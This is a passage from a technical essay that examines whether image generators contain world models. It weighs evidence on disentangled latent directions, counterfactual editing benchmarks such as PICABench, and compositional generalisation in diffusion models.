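The number $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the change. Disentanglement is the degree to which each internal variable controls only one property.

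Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, measure side effects with a score called attribute dependency. Classifiers score each portrait for attributes such as grey hair, glasses and smiling. The researchers move a portrait along a direction until the score of the target attribute $t$ has changed by a set amount, then average the changes in the other $k$ scores:

$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t}\frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

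Here $\Delta l_i$ is the absolute change in the score of attribute $i$, so increases and decreases don't cancel, and $\sigma(l_i)$ is the standard deviation of that score.

Suppose moving in one direction turns someone's hair grey. The glasses score changes by 0.8 and has a spread of 2, so it contributes 0.4. The smile score changes by 0.1 with a spread of 1, and the gender score by 0.4 with a spread of 4, so they contribute 0.1 each. The mean is 0.2. If another direction greyed the hair just as much but changed each of the other scores by 0.05 of its spread, its mean would be 0.05, and it would be better disentangled. The measure covers only attributes that have a classifier, so it could miss a change in the wallpaper behind the person.

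### Directions in GANs

Most of this research began with GANs, because a GAN usually generates an image from a single code of about 512 numbers. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) used labels to find directions in this code. They generated 500,000 faces and scored them for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they fitted a flat boundary between the codes of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring faces. The attribute's latent direction is at right angles to this boundary. Moving a code in that direction gradually turned the head, aged the face or added glasses, depending on the attribute.

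Editing one attribute of a face often changed others. Shen and colleagues measured this by rescoring 2,000 edited faces. In PGGAN, an early face generator, ageing a face also made it look more male. Adding glasses made faces look much older, though ageing them barely added glasses. Age, gender and glasses are correlated in the training photographs, so PGGAN seems to have copied these correlations.

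To reduce a side effect, they subtracted the part of one direction that lies along another:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2$$

If $n_1 = (1, 0)$ and $n_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, removing the part of $n_1$ that lies along $n_2$ leaves $(0.64, -0.48)$, which is perpendicular to $n_2$. Someone has to choose which attributes to hold fixed, and making the directions perpendicular doesn't always separate their effects. StyleGAN, a later design, first converts its random code $z$ into a second code, $w$, and feeds this to every layer. Nearly all the directions in $w$ were already perpendicular, but Shen and colleagues found that age and glasses remained entangled. A nonlinear network turns the code into the picture, so perpendicular directions in the code can still have overlapping effects in the picture.

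In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found directions without using labels. They sampled many codes and computed their principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the codes vary along them. In every GAN they explored, large changes in layout and viewpoint were confined to the first 20 components. For StyleGAN2, the first 100 of 512 components were enough to describe a picture's overall appearance.

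In an experiment on a GAN that draws cats, the first eight components were fixed and the other 504 were randomised. The cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly constant while its appearance and the background changed. When eight random directions were fixed instead, almost everything changed. With this control, the result is fairly strong evidence that the GAN represents geometry with a few components, mostly separate from appearance.

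Härkönen and colleagues judged the side effects of their edits by eye. Making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Some combinations were unavailable. For example, a direction that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on children. A description with separate entries for age and wrinkles would allow a wrinkled child, even if such children are rare in photographs.

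Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman changed individual channel settings instead of moving along whole directions. StyleGAN2 computes 9,088 of these settings from $w$, and each adjusts one channel in one layer. Wu and colleagues compared the three codes using classifiers for 31 portrait attributes. In the table, disentanglement is high if each number captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one number. Informativeness is how accurately the code predicts the attributes.

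| Code in StyleGAN2 | Length | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| $w$ | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Channel settings | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman found single-channel controls for 16 of 26 attributes, including grey hair, but none for "young" or "chubby". On the three attributes they used to compare methods, adjusting a single channel changed other attributes less than moving along the directions from InterFaceGAN and GANSpace did.

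The most separable code is therefore also the longest, nearly 18 times as long as $w$. In normal use, StyleGAN2 computes all 9,088 settings from the 512 numbers of $w$ with linear maps and added constants, so the settings can't all vary independently. Changing just one generally gives a combination that no $w$ would produce.

### Depth maps from a fixed shift

Directions for hair and glasses give little evidence about three-dimensional scenes. In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023) searched a StyleGAN that generates bedrooms for a shift $d$ that turns any of its pictures, $G(w)$, into a depth map of the same room, $G(w + d)$. The same shift worked for all rooms, with no change to the network's weights. Other shifts produced maps of surface orientation, shading and albedo (the colour of a surface apart from the light on it). A search usually used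 about 2,000 rooms, though 200 were often enough.

The researchers compared the maps with those from the depth estimator ZoeDepth. StyleGAN's average error was 0.102, while four other depth networks had errors of 0.124 to 0.139. This comparison favours StyleGAN because the search fitted the shift to ZoeDepth's output. For surface orientation, StyleGAN's error was 0.083, compared with about 0.050 for the dedicated networks.

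As a control, Bhattad and colleagues searched for a shift that swaps the left and right halves of the picture and found none. This shows that StyleGAN can't perform every image operation, but the control is easy to pass. StyleGAN's channel settings act the same way across the whole picture, so they are badly suited to moving content from one side to the other. A harder control would be a map that depends only on nearby pixels and is unrelated to the scene, such as local contrast.

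The depth shift changes the kind of picture StyleGAN draws but not the room, so it is mainly evidence for decodability. A second experiment bears more directly on separate factors. Bhattad and colleagues first added a shift that changes the lighting, then the shift for surface orientation or depth. These maps should stay the same if only the light has changed, and StyleGAN's maps varied much less than those of the dedicated networks. They conclude that StyleGAN's maps are more robust. But the lighting shift may also have altered the room slightly, in which case the dedicated networks' maps should have changed. We can't rule this out without knowing the room's true geometry.

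### The search for a compact code in diffusion models

Diffusion models have no equivalent of $w$. Their noise space is not low-dimensional (*Be Tangential to Manifold*, 2025), and they have a different latent at every denoising step (*Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, 2024).

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, proposed using the activations of the U-Net's deepest layer, which they call h-space. Each denoising step adds an estimate of the clean picture, $P_t$, to a term $D_t$ that restores the right amount of noise for the next step. Kwon and colleagues add a shift $\Delta h_t$ to the deepest layer's activations $h_t$, but only when computing $P_t$. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) writes the edited step in this form:

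$$x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,P_t\big(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t \mid h_t + \Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

The weight $a_{t-1}$ is the picture's share in the noise schedule. The edit is asymmetric because making the same change in both terms has a negligible effect on the picture, as *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) confirms. However, *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) obtained very similar edits without the asymmetry by adjusting the size of the shift. The deepest layer therefore influences the picture weakly in ordinary generation.

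Kwon and colleagues claim that shifting along a direction has the same effect on different pictures, that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the shift, and that the same direction works across denoising steps. Their models covered faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms, with a separate training set for each. They measured the strength of edits and the loss of quality, but these measures could miss unrequested changes in a sharp picture that has the requested smile.

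H-space is also not very compact. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the deepest layer has 8 by 8 cells with 1,280 numbers each, or 81,920 in all, five times as many as the latent. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) notes that some information bypasses the bottleneck, so h-space is also incomplete.

In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in the latent itself. They computed which small changes $v$ to the latent have the largest effect on the deepest layer:

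$$\lVert v \rVert_{\text{pb}}^2 = v^\top J^\top J\, v$$

The matrix $J$ gives the rate at which each activation in that layer changes with each number in the latent. They then moved the latent along one of the strongest directions at a single step. They judged the effects by looking at the pictures and named the directions by hand.

These directions are local. Stable Diffusion has different ones for different prompts, and with the prompt "Lion" the top three all made the picture more like a lion. Directions from different denoising steps resembled each other on sets of similarly framed pictures, such as faces or flowers, but not on ImageNet, with its wide range of objects. Park and colleagues can transfer a direction from one picture to another if the two pictures have similar local structure. A general description of streets would need directions that mean the same thing in every street.

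Designers can also add a compact code. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes diffusion autoencoders, in which an extra encoder compresses the picture into 512 numbers. Shifting this code in a fixed direction then changes hairstyle or another facial attribute consistently across pictures. But the added encoder supplies the code, so this doesn't show that an ordinary diffusion model has one.

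### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes each picture with a few active units, but chooses them from a large set. Kim and colleagues averaged a layer's activations over the grid and described the resulting 1,280 numbers with 32 active units, chosen from a set at least as large as the layer. To test whether a unit responds to one kind of thing, they took the ten photographs that activate it most and computed the standard deviation of their class labels. In the deepest layer, the average standard deviation for pet photographs was 9.48. If the 37 breeds are numbered in order, ten random photographs would have a standard deviation of about 10, so these units had little to do with breed.

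On this score, a unit that mixes breeds 1 and 2 looks purer than one that mixes breeds 1 and 30, although the numbering is arbitrary. The score also comes from sorting existing photographs, so it doesn't show what else would change in a picture if we adjusted a unit.

Later studies did adjust units. To move the apples, Tinaz and colleagues had to change a whole region of the grid, so the apples' position was a pattern across the grid, not a single adjustable number. The anime direction in FLUX.1 worked only with related prompts, much as the GAN's wrinkles had no effect on children. Sparse autoencoders show that generators contain many recognisable features, but these are thousands of features for kinds of objects and styles, not a short list of scene variables.

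### Why good pictures don't guarantee separate factors

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that learning from pictures alone can't guarantee disentanglement. Suppose the pictures come from two or more independent factors $z$. Then there are infinitely many reversible functions $f$ that give $f(z)$ the same distribution as $z$, even though every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$. A second generator could start from $f(z)$, undo $f$ and produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method that uses only the pictures can't distinguish the two generators. As Locatello's *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains, a representation that is disentangled for one generator must be entangled for the other.

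Let $z_1$ be the car's position from left to right and $z_2$ the sun's height, both normally distributed with mean 0 and spread 1. We can define two new variables:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

These are also independent, with mean 0 and spread 1. Changing $u_1$ alone moves both the car and the sun. Both descriptions contain two numbers and produce the same streets, so even a perfect set of pictures isn't evidence that the generator stores the car and the sun separately.

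The theorem doesn't show that real generators lack separate factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores structure that real data may have, and that some models may naturally settle on the disentangled solution. The proof also covers only independent factors, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) expects a similar result for factors that aren't independent. Text-to-image generators also learn from captions, which often mention a car's colour or the time of day.

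Labels help researchers in the same way. In the example, someone who knew the car's position in each picture could find the direction that moves only the car, which raises $u_1$ and $u_2$ equally. If $f$ were curved, there might be no fixed direction that works for every street. A direction found with a classifier is therefore more informative if it has the same effect in many scenes and changes nothing else.

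### What happens when the factors are known

Liang and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown factors by training small diffusion models on pictures of one blurred spot, with the spot's horizontal and vertical coordinates as input. They joined opposite edges of the picture, so a spot that leaves on the right reappears on the left and each coordinate runs around a circle. Storing the two circles separately takes four dimensions, while storing them jointly, as the surface of a ring, takes three.

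The trained network's activations occupied about seven dimensions, four of which stood out. The two coordinates lay in mostly separate subspaces, as expected if the network stored them separately. But the representations of different values of the same coordinate were also almost at right angles to each other, so the network represented column 5 and column 20 more like two categories than like two points on a scale. Liang and colleagues call this kind of representation hyper-factorised.

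So a diffusion model can represent two variables separately without storing either as a single adjustable number. This task was easier than inferring the coordinates from photographs, because the network received them as separate inputs.

### Are age and smile scene factors?

Age, like a smile, is a fact about the depicted person, but it defines an edit less clearly because "age" here covers several correlated traits. If only the head's angle changes, geometry determines where the nose and ears should go, but if only the person's age changes, it isn't clear whether the hair should turn grey or glasses should appear. Glasses are more common among older people, so a direction that adds glasses along with age matches the population, but it is a poor way to age one particular person.

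Head angle, viewpoint and lighting are better candidates for scene factors than the sportiness of a car, because we can state what each should change and what it should leave unchanged. A smile is nearly as good a candidate, since it changes the shape of one part of the face. Sportiness mostly reflects how people photograph cars. The number of named directions in a generator therefore matters less than how many of them correspond to geometric or physical variables.

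### Could a good codec pass?

A short description isn't sufficient to meet the criterion, because an image codec, a program that compresses pictures and restores them, could also produce one. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, for example, shrinks a picture by a factor of 48. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) describes this kind of compression as discarding imperceptible detail, separately from generating the content. This compression doesn't require storing the car or the sun as separate factors.

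The problem is clearer in the row with two squares, whose 200 scenes fit into 8 bits if we number them in random order. Storing the two positions and the depth order separately takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 bits. The single number is shorter, but adding one to it gives an unrelated scene, and we can't use it to combine the red square's position from one scene with the blue square's from another. Compression should therefore count towards a world model only if the parts of the code keep their meaning from scene to scene and give sensible scenes when recombined.

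### How far generators meet the criterion

StyleGAN and its successor partly meet the criterion for the narrow kind of picture each was trained on. A few principal components control pose and viewpoint largely without changing appearance, and there is some evidence that lighting is separate from geometry. Many other attributes still change together, as they do in the training photographs.

On present evidence, text-to-image diffusion models don't meet this criterion. They contain many usable directions, but the directions in Stable Diffusion's latent depend on the picture, the prompt and the denoising step, and nobody has shown that a short list of variables with fixed meanings describes its scenes. Failing this criterion counts less against a world model than a failure of causal use would, because the generator that paints two squares from a 25-number map also fails it but still draws every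 scene correctly.

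## When one thing in a scene is changed, does what depends on it change too?

Suppose a photograph shows a lit lamp on a polished table, with daylight from a window and striped wallpaper behind. Counterfactual consistency requires an editor that removes the lamp to also remove its reflection in the tabletop, the shadow it casts in the daylight and its glow on the wall, while keeping the wallpaper. The computer scientist Judea Pearl described a three-step method for answering such what-if questions, and *Causal-Adapter* (2026) applies it to image generators.

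### Removing the lamp in three steps

Pearl's procedure starts from a structural causal model, in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and from background factors that the model doesn't explain. For the brightness $B$ of one spot on the wall, the function could be

$$B = r\,(w + L s)$$

Here $r$ is the share of light the wallpaper reflects at that spot, $w$ is the daylight reaching the spot, and $s$ is the light it would get from the lamp. $L$ is 1 if the lamp is there and 0 if it isn't.

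The first step, abduction, infers the background factors from the picture. If the spot has a brightness of 60, a plausible explanation is $r = 0.5$, $w = 40$ and $s = 80$. The second step, action, sets $L$ to 0 and keeps the background factors the same. The third step, prediction, recomputes everything that depends on $L$, so the spot's brightness falls to 0.5 × 40 = 20.

A darker stripe beside it with $r = 0.25$ falls from 30 to 10. The light stripe is still twice as bright as the dark one, so the wallpaper is the same even though both values have changed. An editor that removed the lamp but copied the wall's pixels exactly would leave the lamp's glow on the wall.

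Abduction is difficult because several explanations can fit one picture. With $r = 0.75$, $w = 20$ and $s = 60$, the spot also has a brightness of 60, but it falls to 15 if we remove the lamp. The picture alone can't determine which explanation is true, so the most we can ask of a generator is that it apply one explanation to the whole room.

In *SceneForge*, Li, Wicks and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by starting from 3D scenes in which every object and light is already specified. Their program removes an object, updates everything that depended on it, such as support, visibility and shadows, and then renders the new picture. They use the resulting before-and-after pairs to train image-editing models. An image generator has no such update step built in, so it would have to learn something equivalent.

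### Three ways to make the change

A researcher can generate "a table with a lamp" and then "a table" from the same starting noise, with the noise standing in for the background factors. For a real photograph, the researcher first runs the sampler backwards to find noise that reproduces it. But ordinary training doesn't reward a generator for keeping the room the same when the prompt changes. If the second picture shows a different room, we learn that the room depends on both the prompt and the noise, but we learn little about whether the network connects lamps with reflections. Success isn't conclusive either, because a lookup table would also pass.

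Editing activations reveals more, because if changing only the internal variable for the lamp also removes its reflection, later layers must have used that variable to draw the reflection. The interventions that moved objects in Stable Diffusion's images by editing its activations come closest to this test, but their scores cover outlines and depth, not shadows or reflections.

The third option is to give an editing model the photograph and the instruction "remove the lamp". Such models usually learn from pairs of pictures before and after an edit, so they can learn that a dark patch beside a removed object usually disappears too, without representing where the light comes from. In a closed product, a language model may also rewrite the instruction first. We therefore learn the least about the inside of the generator from instructions, but they work on every system, including those without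 public weights.

### Nine hundred edits

In *PICABench*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) tested editing models on 900 such instructions, including turning off a lamp, adding a straw to a glass of water and putting a dog on a pillow. Annotators marked the regions where the physical consequences should be visible. GPT-5 wrote four or five yes-or-no questions for each edit, and people reviewed them. GPT-5 then answers the questions by looking at the marked regions of the edited picture, and an editor's accuracy is the percentage of these answers that match the reference answers. The benchmark was first published in October 2025, and newer models were added later.

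The table shows accuracy for two closed systems and for FLUX.1 Kontext, an editor with public weights. The short instructions only name the edit, while the full ones also explain the physics and describe the expected result.

| Effect | GPT-Image-1.5, short | Nano Banana Pro, short | FLUX.1 Kontext, short | FLUX.1 Kontext, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows and the path of light | 62.95 | 60.53 | 54.96 | 61.74 |
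| Effects of light sources | 73.15 | 70.62 | 57.41 | 68.19 |
| Reflection | 68.13 | 70.32 | 57.50 | 63.24 |
| Refraction | 62.28 | 57.02 | 36.40 | 42.98 |
| Deformation | 65.53 | 64.79 | 51.83 | 58.44 |
| Causality (support, gravity, reactions) | 58.51 | 58.65 | 38.12 | 62.59 |
| Change of the whole scene | 74.39 | 72.74 | 48.79 | 70.75 |
| Local change, such as melting | 71.52 | 70.27 | 47.61 | 61.75 |
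| Overall | 67.05 | 66.16 | 48.93 | 63.30 |

The gap between the two closed systems is too small to rank them, because with roughly 4,000 questions, chance alone could produce a one-point difference.

The 67% accuracy is also a share of questions, not of edits. If errors were independent, an editor with this accuracy would get every answer right for only about 14% of edits with five questions, or 20% of edits with four. Errors probably cluster in the harder edits, so the real share should be higher. But counterfactual consistency requires every answer for an edit to be right, and the overall score makes editors look closer to that than they are.

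Some of the questions test only whether the editor made the requested change. "Is the lamp absent?" counts as much as a question about its shadow. The judge also never sees the original photograph, so it can't tell whether the wallpaper has changed. Pu and colleagues measure that separately, by comparing pixels outside the edited area:

$$\text{consistency} = 10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

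MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference, so a higher score means less change. At 20 decibels, the typical difference is 10% of the full brightness range. In the lamp example, if the wall lay outside the edited area, an editor that correctly darkened it would score worse than one that left the glow.

### What would guessing score?

A judge that tossed a coin would match the reference answers half the time, whatever the picture showed. One that always answered "yes" would probably match them more than half the time, because Pu and colleagues told GPT-5 to frame the questions positively. They don't report the percentage of questions whose correct answer is yes.

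Comparing FLUX.1 Kontext's 48.93% with the coin's similar score is misleading because the editor doesn't answer the questions. The unedited photograph's score would be a more useful baseline. The photograph would fail a question about whether the lamp is absent, but might pass one about whether the other shadows fall in a plausible direction, since it shows a real scene. Pu and colleagues don't report this baseline.

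DiMOO, the weakest model in the comparison, scored 22.52% on changes to the whole scene, such as from day to night. It seems to have left much of the original picture in place, since its consistency on these edits was 22.56 decibels, while most other editors were between 9 and 15. An editor that changes very little can therefore score far below 50%, at least on this kind of edit. FLUX.1 Kontext probably gets much right, but we can't say how much of its score it would have earned by returning the photograph untouched.

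The scores also depend on which model judges the images. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model, replaced GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-Image-1.5's score fell to 56.60%, Nano Banana Pro's to 56.06% and FLUX.1 Kontext's to 41.07%. The order stayed the same, so GPT-Image-1.5's lead isn't due to having a judge that is also from OpenAI. The scores are more useful for comparing editors than for measuring how often each is right. Pu and colleagues also found that the scores correlate with human preferences, but they asked people which picture better matched the instruction, not which was more physically plausible.

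### Does the editor fail to infer the result or to draw it?

If a vase stands on a table and the user asks only for the table to be removed, the editing model has to infer what happens to the vase. If the prompt fully describes the result, the model only has to draw a vase lying on the floor. Such descriptions raised FLUX.1 Kontext's accuracy on causality from 38.12% to 62.59% with GPT-5 as the judge. Accuracy also rose with Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, from 34.04% to 53.16%.

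The network had the same weights in both conditions, so it could draw many results that it didn't produce when the instruction left them out. This is good evidence that it often fails to infer consequences. An intermediate version of the instructions, which gave a brief physical reason but didn't describe the result, raised the score to 49.23%. This increase was a little under half of the gain from a full description. GPT-Image-1.5 also improved with a full description, from 58.51% to 77.07% on causality.

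Some of the gain may come simply from the full descriptions making it clearer which object to change, which would help with the questions about whether the edit took place at all. GPT-5 both expanded the instructions and wrote the questions, so a description may also mention exactly what the judge will check. Better accuracy came with more unrequested change. FLUX.1 Kontext's overall consistency dropped from 24.57 to 21.54 decibels, and Bagel's fell from 28.42 to 15.20 (Bagel is a model that both reads and draws pictures).

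The descriptions helped much less with optics. FLUX.1 Kontext gained 24 points on causality and 22 on changes to the whole scene, but only 6 or 7 on reflection, refraction and shadows. GPT-Image-1.5 gained only one point on reflection. A description can replace knowledge of what usually happens more easily than it can replace a model of where things are. It can specify that a vase falls, but "the balloon's reflection moves with it" still leaves the editor to infer where in the water the reflection belongs.

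So the results suggest that the errors have more than one cause. On causality, a failure to infer consequences accounts for a large part of the errors, but 37% of the answers were still wrong after the instruction had described the result. A model can also infer a result and fail to draw it. In one example, Bagel's written reasoning reached the correct result, but its picture didn't show it.

### Learning consequences from video

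Videos are an obvious source of training data because they contain many examples of one change leading to another. Pu and colleagues built 105,085 training examples from AI-generated videos. One model generated a still picture, and a video generator, Wan2.2-14B, animated a change such as a vase tipping over. The first and last frames became a before-and-after pair, and GPT-5 wrote the matching instruction.

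Further training on these pairs raised overall accuracy by 1.71 points, to 50.64%, for FLUX.1 Kontext and by 3.84 points, to 62.13%, for Qwen-Image-Edit, another open editor. Consistency also rose for both, so the improvement didn't come from changing more of the picture. Qwen-Image-Edit gained most on deformation (8.85 points) and reflection (8.30 points). Its gain on deformation was larger, almost 11 points, when the instructions described the result in full, so the training must have improved how it draws deformation, not only how it predicts what should happen.

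The gains are still much smaller than the 14 points FLUX.1 Kontext gained from full descriptions without any training. Both editors also became slightly worse at changing the whole scene. The source of the video mattered too, since training on 400,000 pairs derived from real videos lowered FLUX.1 Kontext's accuracy to 46.96%. Pu and colleagues take this as support for their targeted pipeline. It also shows that exposure to real physical change isn't enough by itself, possibly because much of what differs between two frames of an ordinary video is unrelated to the instruction.

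### Giving the editor a scene to work on

If plain editors fail because they lack a usable representation of the scene, supplying one should help. *GeoRemover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this for object removal. The user marks only the object, not its shadow or reflection. The program estimates a depth map of the photograph, and a first diffusion model removes the object from that map. A second model receives the photograph and the depth maps from before and after the removal, and generates the new picture. A shadow has no depth of its own, so the first model can work strictly inside the marked area. The second model learns from pairs of photographs, with and without an object, to remove the object's shadow and reflection when its geometry has been removed.

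Zhu and colleagues also trained a version that receives the photograph and the depth map together and does everything in one stage. It scored 56.24 on a standard measure of realism, where lower is better. The two-stage version scored 34.24, and 31.15 with an extra training term that discourages the first model from inventing new objects. The improvement came from changing the geometry first and then drawing from it, much like Pearl's second and third steps, rather than from simply having depth information.

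Their test of shadows and reflections is less convincing. On 200 photographs, they measured how much of each hand-marked shadow or reflection changed noticeably after the edit. Their system scored 73.76%, against 68.29% for OmniEraser, an earlier program. But the measure counts any noticeable pixel change as a success, even painting the shadow bright green.

A failure caused by motion blur is more informative. The blur spoiled the depth estimate, so the depth maps before and after the edit were nearly identical, and the second model left the object in the picture. After Zhu and colleagues filled the marked area with the depth of its surroundings, the object disappeared. The picture therefore follows the depth map, as causal use requires, although the designers had built the depth map into the system.

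*Causal-Adapter* supplies a causal graph instead of geometry. The graph specifies which variables directly affect which others. One experiment uses simple artificial pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. The light's position and the pendulum's angle together determine the shadow's length and position. A small network feeds these four values into Stable Diffusion, whose own weights stay fixed while the small network is trained. When a user moves the light, the causal model recomputes the shadow's values, and the generator then draws the result.

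The table shows the errors after the light was moved. Separate networks estimated these errors by reading the four values from the picture.

| Causal graph | Pendulum angle | Light position | Shadow length | Shadow position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 0.173 | 0.235 | 0.155 |
| Incorrect | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.104 | 0.033 |
| Correct | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.033 |

Without a graph, moving the light could also move the pendulum, because the variables are correlated in the training pictures. The same correlations made the shadow change, often by the wrong amount. With the correct graph, the error in the shadow's length was less than a quarter as large. Feeding in the true shadow values gave almost the same accuracy as using the graph, so the generator could draw the right shadow once the added causal model had computed the right numbers. The pictures are far simpler than photographs,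 and the graph has only four variables, so we can't infer from this experiment how a large editor handles a street or a living room.

Nobody has such a graph ready for ordinary photographs. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling*, Komanduri and Wu (2026) have a vision-language model propose one. The model lists the main concepts in a picture, identifies which affect which, and works out what else changes after an edit. Stable Diffusion XL then draws the result, with extra guidance to keep unrelated regions unchanged. Their instructions to the vision-language model exclude concepts related to lighting, so the method could work out that rain makes a road wet, but it does not cover the lamp's glow on the wall.

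### The newest systems

The newest models in the published PICABench results are from 2025. *WorldCast* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in October 2026, on 320 tasks that require a series of pictures showing how a situation develops. GPT-5.5 judged whether each series completed the task, showed plausible cause and effect, and kept everything else the same. These tasks involve more than a single edit, so the scores aren't comparable with those for the 900 edits.

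In the physical events category, GPT Image 2.5 scored 69.6 out of 100, and its predecessor, GPT Image 2, scored 70.6. Nano Banana Pro scored 56.1, and Qwen-Image, an open diffusion model, scored 6.8. Qwen-Image had to draw all the stages in one grid, which is harder, but GPT Image 2.5 still scored 61.8 when it did the same.

A language model guided each picture that OpenAI's generators made. For GPT Image 2.5, that model was GPT-6 Astra. Yan and colleagues also tried adding help from outside the image generator. The table gives the scores for physical events.

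| Setting | GPT Image 2.5 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Without GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 56.1 |
| Guided by GPT-6 Astra | 69.6 | 68.1 |
| Astra also inspects and revises the pictures | 86.2 | 82.1 |
| Astra first builds a draft with code or modelling tools | 88.6 | 82.0 |

Nano Banana Pro's score rose 12 points with a better language model and another 14 with inspection, with no change to the generator. Inspection lets the system detect a mistake and try again, so part of the 14-point gain may come from extra attempts. But a stronger language model doesn't always help. GPT Image 2's score for physical events fell slightly when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.5 as its guide.

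These results fit those from the fully described edits. A generator draws consequences better when a person, a language model or a simulation in code has already worked them out. For the same reason, we can't attribute GPT Image 2.5's score of 69.6 to its image network alone.

### Can the output show what is inside?

One could object that no test of finished pictures can establish internal structure, since even a lookup table can return the right pictures. A large editor can't have stored an answer for every photograph, but it could still pass many of the yes-or-no questions with rules such as removing the dark patch next to a removed object.

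The objection is right about what passing an output test can prove, but failing one can still count against a world model. If the lamp is removed and its reflection stays, the network either doesn't represent the connection between them or doesn't use it for this edit. The experiments with different instructions narrow this down, because they show that the same weights can draw a result that the network didn't infer. A failure still doesn't prove that the network lacks the information, because it may have learned during editing training to leave alone everything the user didn't mention, which is often what users want.

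Passing could also be stronger evidence if the questions were more exact. A generator can easily pass "Does the cup have a shadow?" by adding shadows where they usually appear. That would be much harder if researchers moved the lamp in ten small steps and measured whether the shadow's direction and length followed the geometry each time. To find where the calculation happens, they would still have to change the network's internal representation of the lamp's position and measure the same shadow.

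### How consistent are the edits?

Current editors only partly meet the criterion. They often change some of what depends on an edit, but the best systems in the 900-edit test still got about a third of the questions wrong, and many of those questions were easier than a test of counterfactual consistency should be. FLUX.1 Kontext does not reliably meet the criterion for any of the eight effects. Its scores are better evidence about an image network because its weights are public and it runs without a hidden planner.

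The newest products probably do better, but part of their consistency comes from language models and repeated checking. The image network itself can probably depict many consequences of a change but can't reliably determine which ones follow. Shadows and reflections are the more serious weakness for the world-model question, because a usable model of the scene's geometry should have helped most with getting them right, and even a full description of the result helps little.

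## Can the generator work out facts about scenes that its training never showed?

A generator that stores a room as a three-dimensional scene has the information to draw it from the far corner, even if no training picture showed that view. A generator that has learned only how photographs of rooms usually look can invent a plausible far corner, but it lacks the information to put the door in the right place. People therefore often treat novel inference as the most telling of the five criteria. In the example of the row with two squares, the generator that looks up training pictures failed only this criterion. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) adds a practical reason: no training set can contain every combination of things users might request.

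A scene can be new in several ways. A blue triangle is a new combination if training showed only blue circles and red triangles. A room can be shown from a new viewpoint, such as the far corner, and drawing that view requires geometry. A vase that falls sideways contradicts what the training pictures showed. A generator could succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

### New combinations of familiar properties

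Okawa and colleagues trained small diffusion models on pictures of a single circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. The 5,000 training pictures covered four of the eight combinations and showed mostly red shapes. They included large red triangles and large blue circles, for example, but no large blue triangles. The models received a code that listed the three properties separately, instead of a caption.

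The model learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training pictures, but it drew too many shapes in red until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it could draw blue shapes that differed from a training combination in one property. The ability to draw the small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two properties, appeared quite suddenly around the fortieth pass.

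Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple model. If the network has a probability $p$ of learning each ability in any time step, the probability that it has learned all $n$ abilities after $t$ steps is

$$P(n) = \big(1 - (1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, the network has a 65% chance of having learned any one ability after 10 steps, but only a 28% chance of having learned all three. After 30 steps, the figures are 96% and 88%. Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring, because the accuracy for a combination is the product of the scores for shape, colour and size. In the experiment, colour improved last and limited the accuracy for the combination.

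These models could also fail completely. When the training set tied small size to triangles, the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on the missing combinations didn't solve the problem, and sometimes overwrote what the model had already learned about colour and shape.

### Abilities that prompts don't reach

A network may have an ability even if it fails a request that calls for it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. At first the models drew something close to a training combination. For example, if the sizes differed more strongly than the colours in the pictures, the models got the size right first and drew small red circles.

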